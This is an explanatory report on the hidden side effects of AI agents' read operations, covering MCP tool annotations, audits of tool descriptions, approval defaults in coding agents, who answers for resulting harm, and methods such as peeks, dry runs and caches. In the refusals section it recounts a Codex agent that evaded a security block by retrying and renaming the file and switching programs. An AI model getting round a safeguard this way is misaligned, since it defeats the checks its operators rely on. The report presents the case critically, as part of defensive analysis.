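Without the log, agents broke a rule in between two thirds and nine tenths of the tasks they completed. A test that scored only completion would have missed these violations. The log helped every model, but even the best one completed only 30% of the tasks within the rules. The log also doubled the cost of Sonnet's runs, from $1.79 to $3.60 a task, because the model had much more to read. One request in the paper's examples produced 88 logged changes in four tables.

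Without a log, an agent has to predict the hidden changes, and the models did this badly. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) repeated the prediction test with some newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at predicting one step ahead, with 0.395, but fell to 0.105 at five steps. GPT-5's one-step score rose from 0.266 to 0.291 when it worked as an agent built to discover the system's rules.

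*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent learns a company's hidden rules by experience. There are 25 rules, and they change between four versions of the company. The agent can read records, or change one and watch what else changes. Learning by changing records is reasonable on a practice system, but on a live one every experiment would alter somebody's records.

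Only writes trigger these hidden rules, so reading is harmless in both benchmarks. The studies that penalize reading either state the penalty, as Ding and colleagues did, or count calls, as Zeng and colleagues did. Their results therefore do not show whether an agent would notice that opening a message had marked it as read, or that its third login had failed for the same reason as the first two.

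A simple test of this could ask an agent to summarise an inbox using either of two tools that return the same text. One tool would also mark each message as read, though its description would not include this. The researchers would record whether the agent compared the read flags before and after opening the first message, and whether it then switched tools. They could also use a comparison that Liu and colleagues propose, between agents explicitly told to make the necessary check and agents that could make it but aren't told to. If only the instructed agents protected the unread messages, the others would have had the means to find the side effect but not looked for it.

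## What tool labels promise and who answers when they are wrong

An agent in such a test could discover the changed flag only by experimenting. Outside such tests, agents normally rely on what a tool's author wrote about it. The program that runs the agent may also use the author's labels to decide whether to ask the user before calling the tool.

### Four hints and their defaults

Since March 2025, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have been able to attach four behavioural annotations to a tool, each true or false. If a server leaves one out, the client (the program that connects the model to the server) should assume a default value. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog suggests how a client might act on each annotation.

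| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation step |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
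| openWorldHint | The tool can reach outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the result for untrustworthy content |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The destructive and idempotent hints matter mainly for tools that are not read-only.

All four annotation names end in "Hint" because MCP does not check whether the annotations are true. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When MCP's designers discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients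 should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers left each client to decide how much to rely on a hint, based on the information it has about the server.

According to the blog post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. Someone who installs a server to look up train times therefore also vouches for its labels, probably without realising it.

A warning of side effects in a tool's label has some use even when the client doesn't trust the label's author, because a dishonest author has little to gain by claiming that a harmless tool changes things. The client can respond to the warning by asking the user, and it needs to trust the author only when the author claims the tool is harmless.

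In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the labels on tools offered by remote servers in MCP's official registry. They asked the servers to list their tools in July 2026, and 4,838 servers returned 98,291 tools. About 74% of the tools had at least one of the four annotations, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and set all four annotations on each. Without that publisher, 47% of tools had no annotation at all. At least 53% of the tools were labelled read-only, or 26% without the publisher. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so they could not determine how many of these labels are accurate. Many of the labels came from a template and may reflect no judgement about the individual tool.

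### What "read-only" leaves out

*Class ToolAnnotations*, Model Context Protocol documentation for C# programmers, defines the read-only label more strictly. Read-only tools have no side effects "beyond computational resource usage" and don't create, update or delete data "in any system".

A $14,000 database query and a query that wakes a paused database both fit this definition, because they only use computing resources. Writing a log entry, sending a read receipt or changing a read flag does not fit, because each creates or updates data in some system. Taken literally, the definition would exclude almost every tool that contacts a server, so tool authors who apply the label to such tools must be ignoring the log. Reading that uses up a shared quota is hard to classify, because the only data it changes is a counter.

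None of the other three annotations fills these gaps. For example, a web search tool and a tool that sends read receipts could both set openWorldHint to true, so a client couldn't tell from that hint that the second one notifies people.

An accurate label can also put a tool's author at a disadvantage. Suppose a mail tool marks each message as read when it returns the text. Its accurate labels are "not read-only", "not destructive" and "safe to repeat". A client that skips confirmation only for read-only tools would ask a user with forty messages to confirm each one. A competing tool that does the same thing but is labeled read-only would run without interruption, and users would probably prefer it.

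A general database tool poses a different problem, because a single label has to cover every query. As the PostgreSQL examples showed, one SELECT can look up an address while another disconnects the website. If the developer labels the tool for its most harmful query, the user has to approve every address lookup, but a label based on a typical query will sometimes be wrong.

### Proposals to extend the labels

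In March 2026, the MCP blog post listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. The two most developed were drafts. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote one, on trust and sensitive data, after they ran into gaps in production. The other was a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The remaining three proposals were each for a single label (unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint).

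The post is mainly about data theft. Instructions hidden in text from strangers can make an agent leak private data if it can both read that data and send messages out. The risk comes from the combination of tools, so according to the post, an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. The tool's side effects are a separate problem, since a tool that marks messages as read does so whatever other tools the agent has.

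An interest group formed in April to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four drafts under discussion, including the two from March. The two new drafts concern checks before a tool call and preferences about which models to use. The group can only make recommendations.

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the next version of the specification on 28 July. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no changes to tool annotations, so that version still has the same four hints and no standard label for price, quota, notifications, logging or waking a service.

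Two changes that the group has left as open questions could help with reads. The first is to let annotations change between calls, so that a database tool could label each query separately. The second is to add annotations to results too. A mail tool could then report that it had just marked a message as read, and the agent could stop after one message instead of forty.

A company that runs both the server and the client could state the price of a call without waiting for a new standard. It could put the price in _meta, a field MCP tools have for private additions. Clients from other developers would ignore it.

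The blog post proposes asking what a client would do differently because of any new annotation. A price label would be useful because a client could ask the user before making any call that costs more than a dollar. A label for calls that create log entries would not, since nearly every remote call creates one and no client would ask about them all. A label for unusually sensitive logs, such as those of a personnel database, might be more useful.

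### How coding agents approve reads

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of 41 popular open-source programs that use MCP and records what each does by default when a model calls an ordinary tool on a server the user has added. AI coding agents traced the code, and a second agent from another company reached the same result for all 20 programs it checked.

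Of the 41 programs, 32 have no approval step. These are 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 software kits for building agents. Of the other nine, seven normally ask the user, Codex CLI decides from the annotations, and Qwen Code lets a language model decide. The table shows how some of the coding agents treat a read.

| Program | What it does by default | What a read-only label changes |
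|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Asks the user | It runs the tool without asking |
| Codex CLI | Decides from the annotations | It runs the tool without asking, unless the tool is also marked destructive |
| Gemini CLI, Zed | Ask the user | Nothing |
| Cline, opencode | Run the tool | Nothing, since they don't ask anyway |

Codex CLI also runs some tools that make changes, if their labels describe them as non-destructive and limited to a closed domain. If the author considered a mailbox a closed domain, Codex CLI would run the honestly labeled mail tool without asking, while VS Code would ask. These defaults may not apply to an agent's built-in tools, such as the one it uses to run "git status".

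The programs also handle approval differently when no user is present. In a test without an interactive user, Codex CLI blocked a call to a tool that deletes notes because no one could approve it. Crush, another coding agent, normally asks for approval but approves calls automatically in this situation.

Yao and colleagues also examined the documentation of seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. They paired each application with each of 269 destructive tools and checked whether anything would require a person's approval. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 open-source applications, nothing would. Adding the seven closed-source ones lowers this to 47.5%. If all seven asked every time, the figure would be

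60.7% × 25 ÷ 32 = 47.4%

so their documentation implies that they nearly always ask before a destructive call. That calculation does not show how they treat reads.

Asking the user for approval would not reveal a hidden side effect. A user who is asked whether to run get_message knows no more about the read flag than the agent does, unless she has used the tool before. Approval dialogs can still limit the damage, because someone who has to approve forty calls will notice that the agent is opening forty messages. But she may stop reading the dialogs and approve everything.

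Labels are partly meant to keep destructive tools from running without the user's approval. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every program asked the user before running any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share of program-tool pairs in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining cases involve destructive tools wrongly labeled as harmless. But users would also face many unnecessary questions. Among tools that had looked destructive at first but turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the program asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Accurate read-only labels would remove many of these questions, but any program that relies on labels will also run falsely labeled destructive tools without asking.

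### Descriptions that do not match the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares tools' descriptions with their code. It illustrates a mismatch with a tool that is supposed to look up a city's weather. The tool's code also saves the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have added these steps for a harmless reason, such as personal recommendations, but neither the user nor the model can learn about them from the description.

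The study covers 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. From these, Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. They audited the other 17,030 with a program called DCIChecker. For each tool, DCIChecker collects the main function, the functions it calls, to a depth of three levels, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then gives the code and description to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, once with a prompt to confirm that they match and once with a prompt to find a mismatch. If the two answers differ, the model gets a third prompt to settle the disagreement.

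The prompt's wording made a large difference. In a sample of 400 real tools that people had checked, the first prompt alone found 47% of the mismatches. The second prompt found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false.

DCIChecker found mismatches between description and code in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it audited, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. In most cases, the description of the tool's main function was wrong or exaggerated. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the mismatches, about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those audited. More tools may have had such effects, because each tool was counted only under its main fault. One real tool returns the text of a document but also leaves files on the disk. Another is described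 as a "local" PDF converter but uploads the PDF to an outside service.

The error rates need some care. The sample of 400 contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. People found 8 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, so the program caught 192 of the sample's 197 real mismatches, or 97%. But it had passed far more tools than it flagged in the full study. If the same error rates apply there, the numbers are:

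real mismatches among flagged tools: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

mismatches among passed tools: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378

The total would be about 2,209 mismatches, or 13% of the audited tools, and DCIChecker would have caught 83% of them. This estimate is rough because the second line depends on just five errors.

Shi and colleagues do not report how many of the 473 tools were presented as reads. The closest category is "state mutation", which they define in their prompts as a permanent change by a tool whose description implies that it only reads. But their examples in this category include a tool that submits orders to an exchange, so the model evidently did not apply the definition strictly. They also did not check annotations, so we can't tell from their study how often the read-only label is false.

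DCIChecker probably also missed many side effects of reads, because it examines a tool's code without running it and doesn't follow calls into outside libraries or services. If a company's document service emails a file's author whenever someone opens the file, the code of the tool that opens it may contain only an ordinary request.

Of the 2,214 servers, 183 had three or more mismatches, and those 183 accounted for 60% of all mismatches. This concentration somewhat supports MCP's approach of trusting or distrusting a whole server, although most servers with a mismatch had only one or two.

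### Why HTTP excuses the client

When a read causes unexpected damage, it may be unclear who should repair it or pay for it. The HTTP standard excuses a client that sent a safe request, because the client "did not request that additional behavior and cannot be held accountable for it". But the standard is a technical agreement and does not settle who owes money.

In a message to the working group that maintains HTTP, Rose (2017) presumes that the standard leaves this judgement to the client because the client cannot know what the server is doing. The server knows, or could know, the effects of a request.

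The server's owner can also usually prevent the harm more easily. 37signals could have changed its own delete links to use a different kind of request, whereas Google's accelerator would have had to work out what every link on every website did. If clients were responsible for effects they couldn't foresee, running a search engine would be too risky.

The excuse therefore depends on three facts: the client did not ask for the effect, it could not have known about it, and the server's owner was better able to prevent it. All three are usually true of a search crawler. A language-model agent usually doesn't ask for the effect either, but it may be able to know about it, and the server's owner may not be better able to prevent it.

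(Rose also pointed out that "state-changing side effects" could easily include log entries. He feared that any wording would be either so specific that it was wrong or so general that it permitted bad behaviour by servers.)

### Agents that can read, notice and repeat

Unlike a crawler, an agent can understand documentation. Suppose an agent has read that opening a message in a certain mail system marks it as read, and it opens one anyway. The agent did not request that change, but it did expect it. HTTP defines a safe method as one where the client neither requests nor expects a change, so on a strict reading, the agent can no longer be excused because it did not request the change.

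Responsibility shouldn't depend only on what the agent knew, because a company could then avoid it by building an agent that never reads documentation. But it's also unreasonable to expect an agent to read everything first, since documentation can be long or wrong, and reading it takes time and money. How much the agent should have found out depends on what was at stake. An agent should read the pricing page before it queries a database that bills by the amount of data, but it needn't look for one before opening a newspaper article.

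Agents can also notice effects as they work. Suppose an agent opens the first of forty messages, and the mail server's response includes the new read flag. The agent may not have been able to foresee that change, but it should foresee the other 39. If its tool discards the flag and returns only the text, the agent can't learn this from the first message, and the tool's author bears more of the responsibility for all forty changes.

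The HTTP rule applies to each request separately, so it does not address the harm that repeated requests can cause together. Suppose 2,000 people ask the same company's agent about a local football final, and each agent sends 500 requests to the club's website. The site can handle 900,000 requests in that hour, so the million requests bring it down. If any one agent had sent nothing, the other 999,500 requests would still have brought the site down. The users could not have known about each other, but the company could have counted the requests.

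HTTP does not really excuse this behaviour, because only reasonable use of safe methods is expected to avoid an unusual burden. The website's owner is also partly responsible, at least for protecting the site from ordinary surges. MCP makes this responsibility explicit for its own servers, which must limit the rate of tool calls.

### The service, the author, the operator and the user

An agent cannot compensate anyone, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. The main candidates are the service the agent reads from, the tool's author, the operator who runs the agent and sets its permissions, and the user who asked for the task. One person can have several of these roles. Tim, who ran up the $14,000 bill, wrote his own script and ran it for himself.

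The case against the service is strongest when it could have offered a harmless way to read and did not, because it knows its own system and can change it once for everybody. For example, a password service could add a confirmation page instead of letting the first request use up a link. But some side effects have a good reason, as when a hospital has to log who opens a patient's record. A database company that publishes its prices and offers a free estimate has also given its customers fair warning of the charges.

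The tool's author can compare the code with the description, which the model cannot do, and can often fix a mismatch with one sentence. Shi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose data flows, changes and unusually high resource use. MCP calls its annotations hints and warns clients not to rely on strangers' labels, but this warning is meant to protect clients and does not entitle authors to write false labels. An author can more reasonably argue that they can't know everything the service does, particularly if the service changes after the tool is published.

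The operator chooses which tools an agent can use and how much it can do without asking. The operator is also often the only party that can see all of the agent's reads, so it is the natural one to hold responsible when the harm comes from repeated reads. The MCP specification recommends that applications ask users to confirm operations. Operators can object that they can't inspect every tool, since the official registry lists tools from 29,242 GitHub repositories. This excuses them for some false labels, but not for running an agent without a spending limit.

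Operators and tool authors sometimes rely on each other to protect the user. Yao and colleagues describe a tool for deleting databases that asks for confirmation through the user's application. If the application can't pass on the question, the tool deletes the database anyway. Cline can't pass on the question and by default doesn't ask before tool calls, so someone using it with this tool would not be asked to confirm the deletion. Another server's author left confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the 41 programs don't. Of the 16 software kits, 12 let developers add an approval step or a check before each call, but none has an approval step by default.

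The user benefits from the task and usually supplies the account, so her name is in the log and she is billed for any charges. It is therefore easy to hold her responsible, though she often had the least information. If she approved a tool described as read-only, she had no reason to expect it to change anything. She is more responsible if she ignored a warning or gave an instruction with obvious costs, such as checking a paid database every minute.

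Different parties can be responsible for different effects of the same task. In the case of the forty unread messages, the tool's author should answer for the lost unread marks if the tool's description did not mention them. If it did, the operator should answer for letting the agent use the tool on an inbox whose owner relied on those marks. The owner bears some responsibility for the four read receipts that went out, because she had given her mail program standing permission to send them, though she may have assumed that only she would open her mail. The operator seems most responsible for the effect of opening the password link, because it let the agent open links from emails without asking. The password service shares the blame if it could have shown a confirmation page first.

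## Ways to gather information with fewer side effects

In many of the earlier examples, the agent could have learned the same thing with fewer side effects. For instance, it could have fetched the forty messages without marking them as read, or asked the owner about the password link. The methods below reduce different side effects and have different drawbacks, so an agent will usually need several of them.

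### Using what the agent already knows

An agent can skip a read if the answer is already in the conversation, in its notes from an earlier task or in documentation from its operator. In the Berkeley study of database agents, hints from a human expert reduced the number of queries. The agents still explored the database, but they needed fewer tries afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that queries exploring the tables fell by only 14%, while queries exploring particular columns fell by 28% and attempts at part of the answer fell by 37%.

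People wrote those hints, so the study doesn't show whether an agent's own notes would help as much. Notes also go out of date. For example, a note that the column "amount" holds the price of each order becomes wrong when a developer renames the column. An agent should store the date and source with each note, and recheck the note before doing anything it can't undo.

### Metadata and peeks

Metadata is information about an item, such as a message's sender, a file's size or the names of a table's columns. To find a supplier's invoice among forty unread messages, an agent can request the sender and subject of each and open only the two from that supplier. The other 38 stay unread, but the agent will miss the invoice if it came from an unfamiliar address.

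Metadata requests also use resources. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* warns that agents' small exploratory lookups can put a significant load on a database when many arrive at once. Broad requests can also return too much data. Liu and colleagues note that PostgreSQL has hundreds of internal tables and indexes before users add any, so listing everything can fill the model's context with thousands of useless rows.

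A peek returns an item's content without the change that an ordinary read would make, as BODY.PEEK[] does for email. BigQuery offers a similar preview for tables, which, according to Google Cloud, returns a chosen set of rows at no charge and without using quota. The agent that paid $6.25 to see ten rows of an order table could have previewed them for free. But a preview can't add up a month's sales, and some services, such as Amazon's SQS, have no peek.

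Peeking can also keep a sender from getting a read receipt. Suppose a landlord emails a tenant about a rent increase and requests a receipt. The tenant's agent peeks at the message and tells her the new rent, so she never opens it. The landlord gets no receipt and may think she doesn't know about the increase. She is free to refuse a receipt, but the agent should tell her that the landlord asked for one.

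### Dry runs and spending caps

A dry run reports what an operation would do or cost without carrying it out. BigQuery's reports how much data a query would process, and Google uses it to limit the cost of its own data agents. Google Cloud's *Manage BigQuery costs for Conversational Analytics API agents* gives the example of an agent that answers questions about street trees in San Francisco. The developer sets a limit of 100 MiB per query, which costs about 0.06 cents at list price. Each query then goes through these steps:

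1. The user asks a question and the agent writes a query.
2. The agent performs a trial run, which returns an estimate of the data the query would scan.
3. If the estimate is above 100 MiB, the query fails without a charge and the agent returns an error message.
4. Otherwise, the agent runs the query.

Ordinary BigQuery queries can have the same kind of limit. Suppose the limit is 25 GiB, or about 15 cents, for a query on the 1 TiB order table with 50 equal columns. A query for one column runs, but a query for every column fails with an error message that gives the limit it would have needed, so the agent can tell how much to narrow the query.

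The limit can stop a query whose actual charge would have been below it. In a clustered table, BigQuery stores related rows together and can skip blocks the query doesn't need. Google Cloud warns that the estimate for such a table is an upper bound, so a query may fail because its estimate is over the limit.

To limit total spending as well, Google Cloud recommends giving an expensive agent its own project, an account with separate billing and quotas, and setting a daily cap there. With a cap of 10 TiB, the agent can spend at most $62.50 a day, enough for 409 queries of 25 GiB. The agent can't use up the quota the company needs for its invoices, but it may have to stop work partway through the day. Google doesn't offer quotas for individual agents, so two agents in one project share a cap. These controls also apply only to customers who pay by the amount of data. A budget alert doesn't stop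 the queries, because it only sends an email.

A dry run reports only the effects its designers included. BigQuery's dry run reports how many bytes a query would read, but not whether the query would slow a colleague's dashboard. Liu and colleagues propose databases that would warn an agent when a query would take unexpectedly many resources and suggest a smaller one, such as a query covering only California instead of the whole United States.

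Operators can set other caps themselves, preferably one for each kind of call, such as a limit of two failed logins per task. The program that runs the agent should enforce these caps, since a model can miscount.

### Copies and shared caches

An agent that needs the same data repeatedly can copy it once and read the copy. Suppose it has 50 questions about last month's orders, and each query on the full table scans 20 GiB. All 50 queries would cost about $6.10. If the agent first saves the relevant orders as a 100 MiB table, the copy costs 12 cents and the 50 queries cost about 3 cents in total, plus a little for storage. A copy also lets an agent try risky reads without disturbing the live system.

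The copy starts to go out of date immediately. If it contains customers' addresses, the company has another set of personal data to protect, and the original's audit log won't show who reads the copy. Saving the copy is a write, so the agent needs write access somewhere. Google Cloud suggests setting an expiry date for saved results, which limits the storage bill and how long a forgotten copy can leak.

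A shared cache saves the results of reads so that later requests can reuse them. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents' tool calls. A language model first labels each call as a request for information or a command, and estimates how long the result will stay valid. The suggested lifetimes are an hour for static knowledge, five minutes for computed results and one minute for real-time data. Fixed rules then keep all commands, and any result with a lifetime of a minute or less, out of the cache.

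More than 40% of the calls in a film recommendation dataset were repeats. The largest cache cut the time per task from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds on that dataset, and from 15.9 to 12.2 seconds on a set of factual questions. The cache increased processor use by about 15% and memory use by about 10%. In a check of 50 calls, the model labelled the type correctly in 98% and the lifetime in 92%. A wrong type label could be serious, because if the model labelled "send Mike a message" as a request for information, the cache might respond to a second identical request by returning the old confirmation, and no message would be sent.

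Zhai and colleagues treat requests for information as generally free of side effects. A cache also prevents repeated side effects, because the service receives only the first read. This is a problem when the side effect is an audit entry that the law requires. If several of a hospital's agents share a cached patient record, the hospital's log will show only one reader. The cache also identifies each result by the tool and its inputs, but not by the user, so requests for "last message" from two people could look the same. A cache that holds private data must therefore keep each user's results separate.

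*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) measures how often a cache returns a wrong answer that a fresh search would have got right. Its learned model for predicting when web pages change did worse on outside benchmarks than simple rules based on how often each kind of information changes. The general patterns of page change it learned from its training data were not enough to predict whether a particular fact had changed on a particular day.

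### Notifications in place of repeated checks

An agent that checks for a new message every minute makes 1,440 requests a day, even if only two messages arrive. Many services can instead notify a program when something changes. Google recommends this for Gmail in *Push Notifications* because it avoids the network traffic and computation of repeated checks. But the operator has to set up a service to receive the notifications, which is hardly worthwhile for a task that needs three checks.

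Notifications can also be incomplete. Mixmax (2016), which makes software for Gmail, found that a notification contained only an identifier, so its program had to send another request to find out what had changed, and the list of new messages it got back was unreliable. Gmail may have improved in the ten years since, but an occasional check, perhaps once an hour, is still a sensible backup.

Where notifications aren't available, an agent can ask for an item only if it has changed, as GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* describes. The first response includes an ETag, a label for the current version, which the agent sends back with its next request. If the item hasn't changed, GitHub returns a short "not modified" response, which doesn't count against the main quota if the agent is signed in. If the agent that sent 5,460 requests about stale pull requests repeated them the next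 day and 5% of the answers had changed, only 273 would count, though GitHub would still have to process all 5,460.

### After a refusal

How an agent should react to a refused request depends on the reason for the refusal. If the agent has made too many requests, it should wait. GitHub tells programs to wait as long as the response specifies or until the quota refills. If the response gives neither time, the program should wait at least a minute, then longer after each further failure, and eventually give up. GitHub may ban programs that keep sending requests instead of waiting.

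Waiting doesn't help with a wrong password, so the agent should stop after the first clear rejection and ask for the new one.

An agent should also stop when security software blocks it. Sophos published a timeline of the Codex agent's attempts to download a Python installer. After the first block, the agent retried within a second and saved the file under a different path. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to another program within three seconds. The installer came from Python's official website, but intruders also change tools after each block. The agent should have reported the block to its user.

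Some refusals are hard to recognise. GitHub returns "not found" for certain private items when the agent lacks permission to see them. An agent that takes this literally may tell its user that a project doesn't exist, or create a second one with the same name.

Asking the user takes up her attention. If a question interrupts her for three minutes and her time is worth $1 a minute, asking costs $3. That is too much for a 15-cent query, but worthwhile for a link like the one the agent found at midnight, where the expected loss was $50. An agent with several questions can save them up and ask them together, unless one is urgent.

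### A separate identity for the agent

If an agent has its own account, its reads appear under its own name, its failed logins don't lock its owner out, and its permissions can be narrower than hers. It may also get its own quota, depending on how the operator sets it up. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, requests that an app makes on a user's behalf count towards her personal limit, so a developer who authorises an agent this way still shares her quota with it.

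The agent should also declare who operates it, so that security teams can adjust their detection rules for it and website owners can contact the operator if it causes trouble. An agent that stays anonymous may also face tighter limits. GitHub, for example, allows only 60 requests an hour without a login.

An intruder can copy an agent's name, so the service needs to check a credential that belongs to the agent. Each new account adds a credential that someone could steal and that an administrator will have to remove later. Giving the agent a separate identity doesn't hide its reads. If a recruiter's agent opens a candidate's profile under the name "recruiting agent, Smith & Co.", the candidate still learns that the firm is interested. The log should record both the agent and the user who gave it the task, so an investigator can find out why the read happened.

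### How forensic examiners work

People who examine computers for evidence, a practice called digital forensics, have long had to deal with the fact that looking at evidence can alter it. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises system administrators collecting evidence after a break-in to minimise changes to access times as well as content. Some common copying programs are therefore unsuitable, because they update the access time of every file.

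Administrators should copy the whole disk bit by bit, then make a second copy for analysis, because the analysis will almost certainly change access times. They should collect the evidence that disappears soonest first, starting with memory, then the disk, then archived backups. Disconnecting a computer from the network stops an intruder from changing it, but may also trigger a program that the intruder set up to wipe the evidence when the connection drops.

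To copy a disk without changing it, examiners connect it through a write blocker, which allows read commands and stops commands that could change the disk. NIST's *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006) reports that just starting Windows XP sent 967 write commands to the drive, and shutting it down sent another 272.

NIST first proposed requiring write blockers to stop all write commands. This was inadequate because SECURITY ERASE UNIT can change a drive's contents, although its name doesn't include "write". The final requirement covers any operation that could modify the drive, including those that the drive's specification leaves undefined. Commands also change over time. Seven versions of one drive standard contained 21 write commands between them, but only four appeared in every version.

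A presentation by NIST (2006) compares two designs for blocking writes to a drive. A blocker that stops only known dangerous commands always allows reads, but it may let a new write command through. One that allows only known safe commands stops every write, but it also stops new read commands. An operator faces the same choice when listing the tools an agent may use without approval. The second design is safer for an unfamiliar system, though someone has to keep the list up to date.

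Laboratories test write blockers, and the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, reports that one of them, the WiebeTech Forensic SATADock, met all four of NIST's requirements. NIST also explains that comparing a drive's contents before and after a test can miss a fault in the blocker. If the drive is too old to understand a new write command, its contents won't change even if the blocker lets the command through. Testers can avoid this problem by recording every command that leaves the blocker. A developer who tests a mail tool by comparing a mailbox before and after could similarly miss that the tool sends receipts if none of the test messages requests one.

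A write blocker would not have protected the forty unread messages, because it blocks commands that modify a drive, and the mail server set the flags in response to a read request. A filter between the agent and the server could have prevented this only if its developer had known in advance to treat BODY[] as a modifying command.

### Changes that examiners cannot avoid

Some evidence exists only in a running computer's memory and disappears when the computer is turned off. The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012), written for British police forces, acknowledges that examining such a computer will change it. The guide's first principle is that investigators should not change data a court may rely on. If they have to access the original data, they must be competent to do so and able to explain the effects of their actions. They must keep a record that would let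 an independent person repeat the work and get the same result. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for making sure these principles are followed.

Forensic examiners prepare by finding out what traces, or "footprint", each of their tools leaves. They then use a script to run the same tools in the same order every time, so they can later tell a court which traces are theirs. A tool's developer could measure the footprint for an agent by running the tool on a test account, recording what changes, and including the result in the tool's description. This would reveal that the tool marks messages as read, but not that opening a particular file starts a payroll system, unless the test account were set up the same way.

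The guide also recommends looking for a less troublesome source. To find out whether two people phoned each other, investigators should request the phone companies' records before they examine the phones. The records are likely to be more complete, and their times are reliable.

### Reporting and restoring changes

An agent can write down the changes it cannot avoid, as the examiners do. Before a read that may change something, it should record the old value, if it can do so without causing the same change. Afterwards, it should tell its user what it changed, what it restored and what it could not restore. Brezinski and Killalea advise noting the difference between the computer's clock and standard time, which would also help someone match an agent's reads with the logs of several services.

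The program that runs the agent should compile the list of the agent's changes from its own records, because models often leave mistakes out of their reports. The user needs to see only the changes that matter to her, but she should be able to view the full list.

An agent should not restore everything it can. The mailbox owner wants her unread marks back, but if an agent resets the access time of a contract, an auditor may conclude that nobody opened it. When an agent changes a record meant to show who read something, it should leave the change in place and note who caused it, as an examiner would. It should never edit an audit log or choose a route to the data to avoid being logged.

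### What researchers have tested

The best evidence for these methods is about their efficiency. Zhai and colleagues measured the time saved by caching, and the Berkeley group measured the queries saved by hints, although both used small sets of tasks. BigQuery's dry runs and GitHub's "not modified" responses are documented features that an operator can check in a few minutes. Laboratories have thoroughly tested write blockers, but those tests were done on disks.

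The other recommendations are mostly engineering judgement. These include separate limits for each kind of call, separate identities, reports of changes, and the rules about when to ask. They follow from how the services work, but none of these studies measured whether they reduce lost unread marks, false alarms or lockouts. The forensic principles rest on long professional experience, but Horsman, in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, questions whether all of them still hold, given how little anyone has updated or re-evaluated them.

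### Why the nightly report failed

Suppose a program queries a 4 TiB table of orders in BigQuery at two every night and emails a sales report to 30 managers. On Monday afternoon, a developer renames one of the table's columns without updating the report's query, so no report arrives on Tuesday. At eight, a manager asks an agent to find out why. An agent that assumes reads have no side effects might do the following.

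| What the agent does | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Opens 25 unread messages in the shared mailbox for alerts | The engineer on duty can no longer see which alerts need attention |
| Tries an outdated password for the report server seven times | The account locks, and the invoicing program that shares it fails at nine |
| Requests ten rows of the order table with every column | The company pays $25 |
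| Receives three messages from the queue of failed jobs | Each job moves closer to the maximum number of receipts |
| Runs the report again to see the error | The program emails an empty report to 30 managers |

The last step produces an error message that names the missing column, so the agent gives the manager the right answer. It could have found the same answer this way:

1. The agent reads its operator's notes, which say where to find the report's code and run history. It already has a copy of the code, so it reads the query there.
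2. It requests last night's entry from the run history. The program failed after four seconds, which suggests that the query never got as far as reading the table.
3. It requests the detailed log from the report server, using its own account. The server refuses because the account lacks permission. The agent notes this and doesn't look for another password.
4. It does a dry run of the report's query. BigQuery checks the query without running it and returns an error, because the table has no column called "amount". This costs nothing.
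5. It requests the table's column names and finds "net_amount".

The agent shouldn't stop here, because someone could have renamed the column at seven that morning, after the report had failed for another reason. It checks the company's record of database changes, which shows that the column was renamed on Monday at 16:40. It then does a dry run with the new name. BigQuery accepts the query and estimates that running it would process 240 GiB and cost about $1.46.

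The agent should stop looking now. Opening the 25 alerts might reveal a second fault, but it is unlikely to change what the agent tells the manager, and it would disturb the engineer. The agent shouldn't guess at the two remaining questions. Someone has to confirm that the new column is the right one for the report, because "net amount" may exclude tax that "amount" included. The manager also has to decide whether to send a late report to 30 people.

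If the dry run in step 4 had succeeded, the agent would still not know the cause. It should then have asked the manager for access to the server's log. The alerts mailbox might also show the cause, but opening the alerts could make the engineer miss one, while asking takes three minutes of the manager's time.

In its reply, the agent gives the cause, asks its two questions and says that it did not open the alerts. It also reports the request the server refused, so anyone who finds it in the server's log will know who made it and why.
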